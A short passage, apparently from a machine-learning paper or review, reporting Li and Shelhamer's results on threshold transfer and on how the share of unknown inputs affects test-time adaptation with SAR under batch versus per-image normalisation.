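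Li and Shelhamer tuned their thresholds once on the test corruptions and once on four other kinds of corruption, and got the same thresholds both times. This shows that a threshold can transfer between kinds of image corruption, but not that it transfers between kinds of unknown class.

For networks that adapt during use, the share of unknown inputs can also change the classifier itself. Li and Shelhamer raised that share from 25% to 75% on corrupted ImageNet images. With the adaptation method SAR, accuracy on known classes fell from 29.6% to 18.4% when the network normalised each image using statistics from the whole batch, which lets unknown images affect how it processes known ones. Accuracy stayed between 53.7% and 55.6% with a vision transformer that normalises each image separately. A network that did not adapt stayed at 18.2% throughout, about the same as SAR's lowest accuracy.
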